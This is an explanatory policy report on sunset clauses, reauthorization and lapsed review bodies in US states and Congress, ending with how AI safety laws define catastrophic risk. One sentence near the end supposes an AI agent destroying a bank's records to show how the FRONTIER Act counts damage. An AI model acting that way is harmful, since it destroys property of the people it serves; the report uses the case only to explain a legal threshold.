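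## Do sunset clauses and reauthorization keep agencies to their purpose?

Sunset clauses end some agencies, but there is little evidence that they keep the others to their original purpose. American states have the longest record of using them. Their legislatures have renewed most of the agencies they reviewed, and have often cut or expanded those agencies' duties in the process. Congress routinely lets spending authority expire and provides the money anyway.

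### What can expire

A drafter can attach an expiry date to a whole law, to the body that carries it out, to one of its powers, or only to the authority to spend money on it.

| What expires | Example | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The whole law | The Sedition Act of 1798, which ended with John Adams's presidency | Its duties and penalties end |
| The body | Many state agencies in Texas | The agency has a year to wind up its business |
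| One power | Some surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 | The agency carries on without that power |
| Spending authority | Many US federal programs | Usually nothing, because Congress can still provide money |

State laws typically set a period of four to twelve years, and one US Senate bill on AI sets seven.

The expiry date forces a decision, but someone still has to find out whether the agency deserves renewal. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a report written for Congress, treats the deadline and the review as separate parts of a sunset law. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) reports that Maine and Louisiana leave the review to the legislative committees that already handle the subject, other states use auditors or legislative staff, and Texas has a standing commission with its own staff. A subject committee knows the agency well, but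 its members may have helped to create the agency and may have worked with its supporters for years. A standing commission can compare dozens of agencies and has less reason to defend them, but it needs a permanent staff.

### Learning from experience, or another chance to lobby

The political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed expiry dates for agencies in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). He complained that Congress passed vague laws and left agencies to settle their meaning in bargains with organized interests. His "tenure of statutes" act would have limited each agency's founding law to between five and ten years, after which Congress would have had to write a new one in light of what the agency had been doing. McMurtry quotes an earlier advocate, William O. Douglas, who as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s urged President Roosevelt to abolish every agency within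 ten years of its creation, before the industry it regulated could capture it. Roosevelt was delighted by the suggestion but did not act on it.

Gersen (2007) makes a more general case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation*. Legislators often have to act before they know how a law will work, and if the law is temporary, they can vote again after seeing the results. They could repeal a permanent law at any time, but somebody would have to start the repeal and overcome resistance from people who had grown used to the law. With an expiry date, the law's supporters have to win a new vote to keep it.

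One of Gersen's cases is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government agreed to temporarily share insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. Congress has renewed the program several times, and in 2007 it extended the coverage to attacks by domestic terrorists. The renewals allowed Congress to adjust the program, but they also turned a temporary measure into a broader one that has lasted more than twenty years.

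Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that legislatures should prefer permanent laws. On this view, expiry dates give lobbyists a recurring deadline but do not restrain spending, and they tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. An industry whose tax break lapses every two years has to keep courting legislators, who have little reason to make the break permanent or let it expire, so they extend it again.

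Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find Kysar's argument persuasive for tax law but think it is applied too broadly. Much depends on who gains from renewal. The beneficiaries of a tax break know exactly what it is worth to them. With a body that reviews dangerous work, the best-organized group may be the firms under review, and the people the body protects may not be organized at all. Lobbying would then push toward expiry or a weaker renewal. Lobbying can also be useful, because a group that wants a law renewed has a reason to produce evidence that the law works.

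Baugus and Bose concluded that lobbying was not the main reason state sunset laws exist, although they had expected to find that legislatures used sunset reviews mainly to attract donations and favors. They looked for signs that legislatures had arranged the process for this purpose. Of 25 states with usable information, five had given the decision to a committee more partisan than the legislature as a whole, four had involved legislative leaders, and only one had done both. These measures are crude, and Baugus and Bose don't rule lobbying out.

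One theory is that sunset laws help legislatures bargain with governors and agencies. An agency works under the governor every day, while most state legislatures meet part-time. Legislators can threaten to cut the agency's budget, but the agency usually sits inside a larger department, and few people believe a threat to defund the whole department. Under a sunset law, the agency closes unless the legislature votes to keep it, so the governor and the agency must take legislators' wishes seriously.

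A sunset clause reduces agency drift by giving legislators influence over the body when it comes up for renewal. Those legislators may have different aims from the ones who wrote the statute, so each renewal also exposes the body to legislative drift.

### The state sunset laws

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the local chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* reports that three more states adopted one that year and nineteen in 1977. By 1981 the total had reached 36.

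Many states soon lost interest in sunset laws. In a 1990 survey that both Daniels and McMurtry cite, Richard Kearney found that 12 of the 36 states had repealed or suspended theirs. Kearney attributed this to the time and money that reviews took, intensive lobbying, low public participation, and disappointment that so few agencies had closed. Nearly all of the 12 had legislatures poorly equipped for such detailed work, though some had ended a fair number of bodies, including 28 in Arkansas. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports that South Carolina abandoned its program in 1998 after legislators found that reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programs.

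Later counts of sunset states disagree, largely because they define "sunset" differently. McMurtry found at least 18 states with active laws in 2002 and at least 13 that had dropped theirs or let them go dormant. Baugus and Bose list only five repeals, but they also count as sunset states those that merely allow an expiry clause in a particular law, so a state that has stopped reviewing its agencies systematically can still appear on their list.

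Daniels reports that sunset laws had ended 271 state boards and agencies by 1982 and 325 by January 1989, or roughly 45 a year in the first six years and about 8 a year afterwards. The two totals come from different surveys, and some of the slowdown must reflect states dropping out. Even so, the pattern suggests that the first reviews closed bodies that few people would miss, leaving less to close in later ones.

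Baugus and Bose collected 505 sunset reviews from 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014, and found that legislatures had ended 104 (21 percent) of the boards or laws reviewed. But 79 of the 104 were in Ohio, which reviews an unusually large number of small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11 percent. Alaska, Arizona and Connecticut ended nothing in a combined 38 reviews.

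If sunset laws restrained government as a whole, states with them might spend less. Baugus and Bose cite a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller that found slightly lower spending in those states, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Ryan Quandt makes a much bolder claim in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which summarizes his research with Tanner Jones on about 60 years of state data. They associate adopting sunset provisions with a 27 percent rise in real output per person within ten years, or about $9,000, with the gains tapering off after about five years. This is an implausibly large return on reviewing agencies, and the estimate becomes meaningfully smaller when they exclude poorly matched states. Other causes could also explain the rise, since many states adopted their laws within a year or two of each other, and Alaska did so in 1977,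 the year oil began to flow through its pipeline. The early peak does fit the idea that first reviews clear a backlog, but economic output doesn't show whether an agency kept to its purpose.

### Texas and how it counts savings

Texas created its Sunset Advisory Commission in 1977, and federal bills have since copied the model. The commission has ten legislators and two members of the public. Most agencies under the law get a closing date 12 years ahead. As the date approaches, the agency evaluates itself, the commission's staff investigate and publish a report, and the commission takes public testimony and votes on recommendations. The legislature then considers a bill to continue the agency.

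The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) reports 603 reviews since 1977, with 42 agencies and programs abolished and another 54 consolidated. Outright abolition followed about 7 percent of reviews. McMurtry notes that in 2001 the commission's guide listed 44 abolitions and 11 consolidations. The true total of abolitions cannot have fallen, so the commission has probably reclassified some of them as consolidations. This suggests that even the commission finds it hard to distinguish closing an agency from merging it.

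The commission also claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it received. These figures are largely forecasts. The commission must by law estimate the fiscal effect of its recommendations, and it adds those estimates to its total once the legislature has acted.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) puts the net saving from the 2025 round at $135 million over five years. Changes at the prison department account for $151 million, and costs at two other agencies reduce the total. Nearly all of the prison figure comes from a staff estimate of what Texas will save by placing inmates in rehabilitation programs sooner. Over the first two years, the whole package will cost the state about $1.8 million. The commission included the $135 million in its $1.1 billion of claimed savings, so about an eighth of that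 total had not yet been saved.

The claimed return has also declined. It was $42.50 per dollar in 2001, according to McMurtry, and $27 in a Nevada study of the years to 2009 that Baugus and Bose cite. The periods differ slightly, but a cumulative average can fall from $42 to $17 only if recent reviews have returned much less than early ones. One would expect this if the first reviews had dealt with the most obvious waste.

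In the latest round of Texas sunset reviews, nine of the 12 entities under review were not subject to abolition. Of the other three, the legislature continued the prison department for 12 years, also continued the information technology department, and abolished the Texas Lottery Commission. The state lottery still runs under another agency.

### Federal committees and federal money

Congress has never adopted a general sunset law. In 1978 the Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill that would have required a review of nearly every federal program at least once every ten years, but it did not become law. But expiry dates are common in two areas.

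Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a committee that advises the government ends after two years unless a statute sets a different term or somebody formally renews it for another two. McMurtry suggests this was perhaps the first federal example of the sunset idea. If an agency set up the committee, the agency's head can renew it without a vote by legislators, so the person who receives the advice also decides whether the committee continues.

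This arrangement probably does more to clear away forgotten committees than to restrain active ones. An official can let an unwanted committee lapse, but can also renew a committee after finding new uses for it. Although the renewal requires a charter that states the committee's objectives and scope, the same official can ask for a broader charter.

Time limits also apply to spending authority. A federal agency's founding statute usually has no end date, but a separate provision, called an authorization of appropriations, often covers only a few years. It guides Congress on how much money to provide. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (August 2026) identified 1,447 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. Congress had still provided $494 billion for activities under 512 of them.

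House and Senate rules can block money for a program whose authorization has expired, but Congress has often waived or suspended them. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, 49 percent of the expired provisions had lapsed at least ten years earlier, and the oldest dated from 1980. In fiscal year 2024, $320 billion of the $516 billion tied to expired authorizations went to activities whose authorizations had lapsed more than a decade before.

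These figures count provisions, and one program may have several. For 935 expired authorizations in 2026, the office identified no sum because it could not clearly link them to any appropriation, but the work may still have continued. A program with an expired authorization is generally still legal, because its founding statute remains in force and Congress has voted the money.

In these cases, the periodic review has lapsed. The committee that wrote the program's mandate no longer has to revisit it, and the committees that provide the money concentrate on how much to spend. An agency can drift for years this way. But without a reauthorization bill, legislators also have one less occasion to add tasks, so neglect may sometimes preserve an old mandate fairly well.

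### How long agencies last anyway

Judging whether sunset clauses end agencies requires knowing how many would have ended without them. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that of 175 organizations that existed within federal departments in 1923, 148 (85 percent) still existed in 1973.

David Lewis reached a very different figure in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), which followed federal agencies created after 1946 and found that 62 percent had ended by 1997. The gap arises partly because Kaufman began with organizations that already existed on a given date, which underrepresents short-lived ones, whereas Lewis followed agencies from their creation. Daniel Carpenter and Lewis (2004) later found that an agency's risk of termination rises at first and then falls as it ages. They explain that politicians need time to learn that an agency is failing.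 If they are right, a first review after a year or two would come too early to reveal much.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) studied every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003. Programs often ended or changed, and were most likely to do so when the partisan makeup of Congress differed from that of the Congress that created them. This is direct evidence of legislative drift, and it suggests that a program's survival depends partly on elections and not only on how well it serves its purpose.

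None of the four studies isolates the effect of an expiry date. Lewis found that more than half of postwar federal agencies closed without any general sunset law, so the 11 percent of agencies that state legislatures ended in reviews outside Ohio looks low. The comparison is loose because Lewis's figure covers up to half a century, while the state figure covers single reviews. A state board that faced four reviews, each with an 11 percent chance of ending it, would have a 37 percent chance of closing.

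### Do the survivors do less?

Counts of terminations show whether agencies still exist, not how far their scope extends. A legislature can close many agencies while those that remain take on more.

The Texas Sunset Act requires reviewers to look for mission creep, though it does not use the term. They must identify any activities "in addition to those granted by statute" and the authority for them, and consider how far those activities are needed. If reviewers find the unauthorized work useful, the natural recommendation is to authorize it. The legislature may then make the drift permanent, so that it no longer counts as creep even though the agency's scope is still wider than its founders intended.

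Texas has the clearest examples of cuts. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, it eliminated 68 types of license, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 people and businesses, including licenses for guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers. For reviews of occupational licensing, the Act now also defines the public interest as protection from "present and recognizable harm" and excludes "speculative threats". Under this definition, it would be hard to justify a license for guard dog trainers or a body whose whole purpose is to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

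The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation shows how closing one body can enlarge another. For decades the legislature had given it new programs and troubled ones from elsewhere. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* describes a 2020–21 review that found these additions had stretched the department's ability to take on more without harming its service. The legislature responded by eliminating 29 licenses. Four years later it abolished the Lottery Commission and gave the same department the state lottery and the regulation of charitable bingo. The Sunset commission counts the Lottery Commission as an abolished agency, although the department now does its work.

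Maryland did something similar on a smaller scale. According to Baugus and Bose, it ended its State Board of Electrologists because too few people worked in the profession, which removes hair with electric current, to support a separate board. The state continued to regulate electrologists through a committee of the Board of Nursing.

Renewal can also add duties to the body under review. In 2025 the Texas prison department had to start preparing long-term plans for its buildings, and the parole board had to collect and analyze more data. These duties are mostly procedural and may well be sensible. The information technology department had to give other agencies more training and help with their purchases, which is closer to a new service. In the same session, a separate bill moved that department's cybersecurity work to a new state agency, the Texas Cyber Command, so the department's overall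 scope may have shrunk.

Kearney reported that Florida had ended 90 agencies under its sunset law since 1978 and created 104 new ones. Daniels cites these figures as an irony of the system, though some of the new agencies may have replaced old ones or done less than they did.

Baugus and Bose also list a sample of 15 reviews from several states. Legislatures renewed five bodies or laws without significant change and seven with significant changes or recommendations, abolished two, and postponed one decision. The sample is not representative, and we can't tell from the list whether the changes expanded or reduced duties. A researcher could find out by comparing each body's statutory duties before and after renewal. Texas would be a good place to start because the commission posts its reports back to 1978.

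The commission's own work has expanded too, although lawmakers set it up partly to limit the growth of government. The legislature has told it to examine agencies' cybersecurity, their use of AI and whether they sell personal data. These additions were deliberate, and each is easy to defend. According to McMurtry, the commission nearly lost its place in Texas government in 1993, but its friends in the legislature saved it.

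### How often to hold the vote

A short renewal period lets legislators correct drift sooner, but it also gives them more occasions to end the body or change its purpose. Suppose founders want a review body to keep one narrow mandate for 35 years. It would face two renewal votes in that time on a 12-year cycle and eight on a four-year cycle.

This example assumes that each vote has an 11 percent chance of ending the body, the rate in the reviews outside Ohio, and that each renewal has a 1 in 4 chance of adding a task outside the mandate. The second figure is invented because nobody seems to have measured it. If the votes are independent, the results are:

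| Renewal cycle | Votes in 35 years | Chance the body survives | Chance it survives with no added task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 2 | 79% | 45% |
| 4 years | 8 | 39% | 4% |

Frequent votes do less harm than the table suggests. A legislature is less likely to change its mind about a body four years after renewing it than twelve years after, and some of the added tasks might have arrived through other bills anyway, since the Texas Act expressly leaves the legislature free to pass any other law about an agency between reviews. The table also leaves out a benefit of frequent votes, because eight reviews would catch more unauthorized growth than two.

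But a legislature can reverse an agency's drift more easily than it can remove a task it added by law. If an agency has drifted, legislators can cut its work back at the next renewal, as Texas did with some of its licenses. A task added by law acquires its own staff and supporters, who will defend it at the next hearing. Founders therefore have reason to choose a short renewal cycle if they worry mainly about the agency, or a long one if they worry mainly about later legislators.

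A later legislature can also remove the expiry date. The USA PATRIOT Act originally set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly and then, in March 2006, made 14 of them permanent.

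## What happens when a review body or its authority lapses?

The effect of a lapse depends on what the rest of the law still requires. If people still need the missing body's approval, their work stops. If the duty to seek approval also expires, the work continues without review. If an older law covers the same work, that law applies again. American lawmakers have produced all three results, sometimes unintentionally.

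### The ethics board that nobody reappointed

In the 1970s the US health department adopted a rule on in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. The department could not fund research on human IVF until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the proposal and advised on whether it was ethically acceptable. The rule did not require the board's approval, so the secretary of health could fund a project that the board had reviewed and judged unacceptable.

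The board operated from 1978 to 1980, according to the National Academies' *Past Commissions and Advisory Boards*. In 1979 it concluded that IVF research could be ethically acceptable under certain conditions. The department then let the board's charter run out, and no secretary appointed a new board. The rule stayed in force, so the department could not fund any IVF research. *Past Commissions*, a page from a later federal bioethics council, calls the result a 15-year moratorium, although the rule's repeal came only 13 years after the board ended.

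The lapse stopped publicly funded research without anyone having to vote for a ban or defend one. Funding the research required the secretary to make an appointment that would have started a public fight over embryos, so opponents needed only inaction. The rule applied only to federal money, so private clinics went ahead, and one of them delivered the first American IVF baby in 1981. The lapse left this private work without federal ethical review.

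Congress removed the requirement in the *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993*, and few people noticed. In *The Case of the Missing Moratorium*, published by the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, an opponent of the change describes asking congressional aides how the moratorium had ended and finding that they could not remember what the bill was about.

The 1993 Act also reversed the default, so that the absence of an ethics board now favors the research. If scientific reviewers recommend a project, the secretary may not refuse on ethical grounds to fund it without first convening a board. In 1996 Congress began to forbid federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Much of the field still went without federal money, but this time because legislators had voted to withhold it.

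### A ban made by disabling the reviewer

Congress has also blocked research deliberately by preventing the required review. Testing an unapproved drug or biological product on people requires the FDA's permission, and the FDA holds that this requirement covers attempts to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. Since December 2015, a rider (a provision attached to a spending bill) has stopped the FDA from considering trials that involve embryos with heritable genetic changes.

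FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* describes the version in the bill for fiscal year 2027, which bars the FDA from spending money to receive such an application and bars any such application from going into effect. Under the FDA's ordinary rules, a trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives an application unless the agency objects. Without the second provision, a researcher might argue that 30 days of silence amounted to permission.

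The rider, and therefore the ban, lasts only as long as the spending law that contains it. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the bill, left the rider out. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, called the rider "a blanket denial" that ignored the merits of individual cases. But Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that both accepted an amendment to restore it. Bishop had been torn, but came to see the rider as a safeguard until the committees that set policy on the issue took it up.

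The rider that blocks FDA review of embryo editing was still in the spending bill seven years later. It is easy to renew because Congress has to fund the government anyway, and anyone who proposes dropping it has to defend embryo editing in public. If it lapsed, the FDA's usual review would resume, so embryo editing would still be regulated.

### Chemical plants without inspectors

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required security measures at sites whose chemicals terrorists might steal or release. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ran the program and by 2023 had classified about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors were to visit every two years.

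Congress had extended the CFATS program four times before it came up for renewal again in July 2023. Only two days before the deadline, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). On July 26 Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the extension, a shortcut that avoids a long debate but fails if a single senator objects.

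Senator Rand Paul objected to extending the program, according to the Congressional Record (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2023). He offered to let it continue if the Senate attached a separate bill requiring officials to check every new proposal for overlap with existing programs. Peters would not accept what he called "a completely unrelated bill", so Paul blocked the extension. The Senate left for its summer recess and the program ended.

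Paul also objected to the program itself. He complained that the responsible committee had held no hearings on the program's effectiveness since the last renewal. He thought companies would protect their plants without it, and that the cost of compliance kept smaller competitors out. A 2021 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, partly supported the charge of overlap. It found that six of eight other federal programs had some requirements that duplicated those of CFATS, but also that exclusions in the law might leave some sites insufficiently regulated. An expiry date is supposed to make legislators examine such questions, but in this case the deadline came before the committee had held hearings on them.

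After the chemical security program's authority lapsed, CISA stopped its inspections and high-risk sites no longer had to maintain their security plans. Murray (2024), in *State of Chemical Security*, estimated that the agency had missed about 1,650 inspections in the first year. Since 35 percent of past inspections had found at least one problem, this suggests that roughly 577 sites had an undiscovered security gap. Murray, who ran the program, wanted Congress to revive it, and the estimate assumes that past rates would have continued. It also counts security gaps, which are much more common than attacks.

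CISA also stopped checking workers against the federal terrorist watchlist. In *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023), written four months after the lapse, Murray estimated that companies had made access decisions about roughly 36,000 people without this check, and thought CISA would probably have found someone with terrorist ties among them. The program had identified 13 people on the watchlist among about 500,000 checked, or one in 38,000. At that rate, a group of 36,000 has about a 61 percent chance of including at least one.

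More than three years later, Congress has not revived the program. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that CISA cannot collect the information it would need to identify high-risk sites. CISA has not assessed the effects of the lapse, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form auditors can readily review. GAO recommended a voluntary system for vetting workers, because companies cannot check the watchlist themselves. The department rejected the recommendation, although the old vetting program had cost only about $500,000 a year.

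In September 2024, 14 months after the program ended, CISA still had 214 people working on chemical security and had filled 96 percent of the posts. A year later it had 52. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2026), gave the program's expiry as a reason to cut 178 posts and the remaining voluntary services. But CISA was also losing people through the government's resignation offers, so the lapse explains only part of the decline.

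### An expanding office that Congress let expire

After the Watergate scandal, Congress wanted prosecutors who could investigate senior officials without answering to the administration. Under a 1978 law, a panel of three judges appointed an "independent counsel" when the attorney general applied for one. The judges could later widen the assignment. Kenneth Starr started with an Arkansas land deal involving President Clinton and eventually investigated whether Clinton had lied about an affair with Monica Lewinsky. The judges approved that extension at the attorney general's request, but Congress did not decide on it.

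The Federalist Society's *The Independent Counsel* (1999) counts 20 publicly named counsels in 21 years, seven of them appointed to investigate officials in the Clinton administration. By then politicians in both parties had come to dislike the independent counsel law, and Kenneth Starr, himself an independent counsel, advised Congress not to renew it. The law expired on June 30, 1999.

This expiry date did prompt a review. Former Senate leaders Bob Dole and George Mitchell chaired a bipartisan project on what should follow the law, and it reported six weeks before the deadline. The attorney general issued replacement rules on the day the law ended, according to testimony in Brookings' *Attorney General's Special Counsel Regulations* (1999).

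The new rules relied on attorneys general's existing power to appoint a "special counsel" from outside the department. But the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsel Law Expiration and the Appointment of "Special Counsels"* (2002) explains that the attorney general can overrule a special counsel. The advocacy group Public Citizen complained that this left investigators "at the mercy of top justice officials". In getting rid of an office whose investigations kept growing, Congress had also given up the independence that the office was created to provide.

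Counsels already at work could finish their cases. David Barrett, whom the judges had appointed in 1995 to investigate the housing secretary, Henry Cisneros, published a final report in 2006. Letting investigators finish avoids abandoning a case halfway, but a drafter who allows this should also set a deadline.

### A board that expired before it met

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created a Research Policy Board to recommend ways of reducing the paperwork that comes with federal research grants. The Act gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) one year to set up the board and set the board to expire on September 30, 2021.

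OMB never formed the board in that time. GAO's *Federal Research Grants* (2021) reports that OMB blamed a provision in spending laws that barred the health department from using money to change how the government pays for universities' overhead costs. OMB thought the board would inevitably discuss those costs, so the department might be unable to take part. The department disagreed because the board could only give advice, and GAO found no basis to dispute this. OMB could avoid forming the board without winning the argument, because the board's authority would run out while the disagreement continued.

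Even afterwards, the spending laws for 2022 and 2023 allowed the National Institutes of Health to use money for the board. Good Science Project's *Mystery Language in the Federal Budget* reports that several well-placed people, when asked, did not know why. By February 2026 Congress had extended the board's authorization to the end of September 2026. GAO noted in March 2025 that OMB still had not set up the board, and lists its recommendation to do so as open.

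The drafters could have avoided this by starting the five-year clock at the board's first meeting. They could also have let someone else appoint the members if OMB missed its deadline.

### Who gains from a lapse?

The default determines who benefits if nobody acts, and therefore who has a reason to delay renewal.

| What happens at the lapse | Cases | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| The activity stops | Federally funded IVF research; trials with edited embryos | Opponents of the activity |
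| The activity continues unreviewed | Chemical facilities | Firms that find review costly, and opponents of regulation |
| Older law applies | Independent counsels; Research Policy Board | Officials whom the older arrangement leaves in control |

The chemical industry does not fit this table well. Peters told the Senate that Dow, BASF, the American Chemistry Council and the US Chamber of Commerce all supported a longer extension. Large companies had already paid for their security measures and valued a watchlist check that only the government could provide. They may also have benefited, as Paul suspected, from rules that smaller rivals struggled to afford.

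A senator stopped the renewal because he wanted something else in return. The more people want a law renewed, the more a legislator can ask for letting it through, whichever default applies. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes Paul, who now chairs the committee, taking a similar position on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. A long-term renewal has support in both parties, but Paul insists on adding a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

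If dangerous research must stop when its review body lapses, researchers and companies will lobby for renewal because they cannot proceed without it. They would have no such reason to lobby if the work could continue unreviewed, and the public might not know that the law had expired. But stopping the work also lets opponents block the research by keeping the review body's seats empty, as the IVF case shows.

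### Preventing an accidental lapse

A law can include an automatic short extension in case the legislature misses the renewal deadline. A clause might read: "If neither house has voted on renewal by the expiry date, this Part continues for one further period of 12 months." Congress usually votes on each extension instead, often as part of a stopgap funding law. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) describes a stopgap law from September 2026 that also extended the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge fees under a chemical safety law.

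Repeated extensions can also cause problems. The cyber law's current extension ends on December 11, 2026, and *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the law to run through 2035. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. An automatic extension would at least close the gap between one stopgap and the next. If it can repeat without limit, the law becomes permanent and nobody has to review it, much as happened with federal spending authorizations, but a statute can avoid this by allowing only one automatic extension.

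A guaranteed vote deals more directly with obstruction. The law could require each house to vote on a plain renewal at least six months before expiry, with limited debate and no amendments. In 2023 this would have stopped Paul from making the renewal depend on another bill. It would also have stopped other legislators from adding new tasks to the program, which would help keep its mandate narrow. But a ban on amendments also prevents legislators from cutting back a body that has drifted beyond its mandate. A guaranteed vote also would not address Paul's complaint about the missing hearings unless the law required a published evaluation beforehand.

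In the United States, a guaranteed vote depends on the legislature's willingness to keep the guarantee, because the House and the Senate can each change their own rules. Paul's objection also didn't prevent the Senate from voting on CFATS later. Senate leaders could have spent several days of floor time on the bill after the recess, or at any point in the following three years. A guaranteed vote would force a decision, but legislators could still vote against the bill.

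Staggered expiry spreads the risk by giving different powers different end dates. Suppose each renewal has a 10 percent chance of failing by accident. If three powers expire together, the body has a 10 percent chance of losing all of them. If they expire separately and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three falls to 0.1 percent, but the chance of losing at least one rises to about 27 percent.

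Staggering therefore helps only if the remaining powers are useful on their own. The Congressional Research Service warned that the 18 chemical security standards depended on one another. Watchlist checks, for example, supported controls on access to buildings and computers. If a review body's powers are linked in this way, losing one could disable the others. Separate expiry dates also require more votes, which brings the drawbacks of a short renewal cycle. The renewals may also fail together, because the same senator can block all three.

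Another option is to let a body's powers expire while its staff and records remain. Restarting a program is much slower if the people who understood it have left. Murray warned in 2024 that even if Congress renewed CFATS, CISA would face backlogs of inspections, security plans and names to vet. The later staff cuts can only have made this worse, and companies told GAO that they had lost contacts who knew their sites well. To protect such a team, the law would need to give it duties and funding that do not expire with its powers, and should also require it to keep its data usable.

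When a program lapses, its staff may look for other work to do. After the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program ended, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) expanded the services of ChemLock, a voluntary program it had started in 2021. CFATS inspections had covered only high-risk sites, while ChemLock was open to any facility with dangerous chemicals. The help was useful, but the number of sites the agency might work with grew from about 3,200 to perhaps 45,000. A drafter who wants to keep the staff through a lapse without widening their mission could limit them in the meantime to maintaining records, advising the sites they already covered, and preparing to resume reviews.

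## How do AI laws and bills define what may be reviewed?

Most American laws and bills on advanced AI confine review to catastrophic risk, which they define by a number of casualties or a dollar amount of damage and a short list of causes. Few have an expiry date. A 2025 Senate bill, by contrast, has a broad list of harms and a program that ends after seven years. The European Union's rules are broad and have no end date.

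California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for laws with a narrow scope. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national system in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill also known as S. 2938, would create a seven-year program. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office".

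The American texts in the table apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very expensive models reach. The European threshold is a tenth of that.

| Text | Harm covered | Main exclusions | Expiry | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident with a listed cause | Publicly available information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | None | Developers assess themselves; a state emergency office receives incident reports |
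| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| FRONTIER Act | California's definition, widened to include help with cyber weapons | The same three | None for the Act; emergency orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | An under secretary of commerce and licensed private verifiers |
| S. 2938 | "Adverse AI incidents", including erosion of civil liberties, competition and labor markets | None | Program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it | Department of Energy |
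| 2024 Senate bill | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks | All other risks, in the tests it requires | None | AI Safety Review Office, Department of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Military and national security uses; models built only for scientific research | None for the Act; some powers run for five years and renew by default | The EU's AI Office |

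The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would follow, and these adopted California's term and lower threshold.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups the Illinois law with California's and New York's as closely related frontier safety statutes. From 2028, the Illinois law requires large developers to have an annual independent audit, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

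### The FRONTIER Act's definition, step by step

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must first be "foreseeable and material" and come from a developer's work with a frontier model. That work includes developing, storing and using the model as well as releasing it, so the Act covers a model that a developer runs only in its own laboratory.

The model must also pose a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough, but 50 deaths alone would not. Property may be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If an AI agent destroyed a bank's records, the damage would include the cost of the lost records but not the drop in the bank's share price.

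All of this harm must arise from a single incident. A thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion without meeting the definition. But the bill doesn't define "incident", so a regulator could argue that the frauds were a single incident if one model carried them all out in one week.

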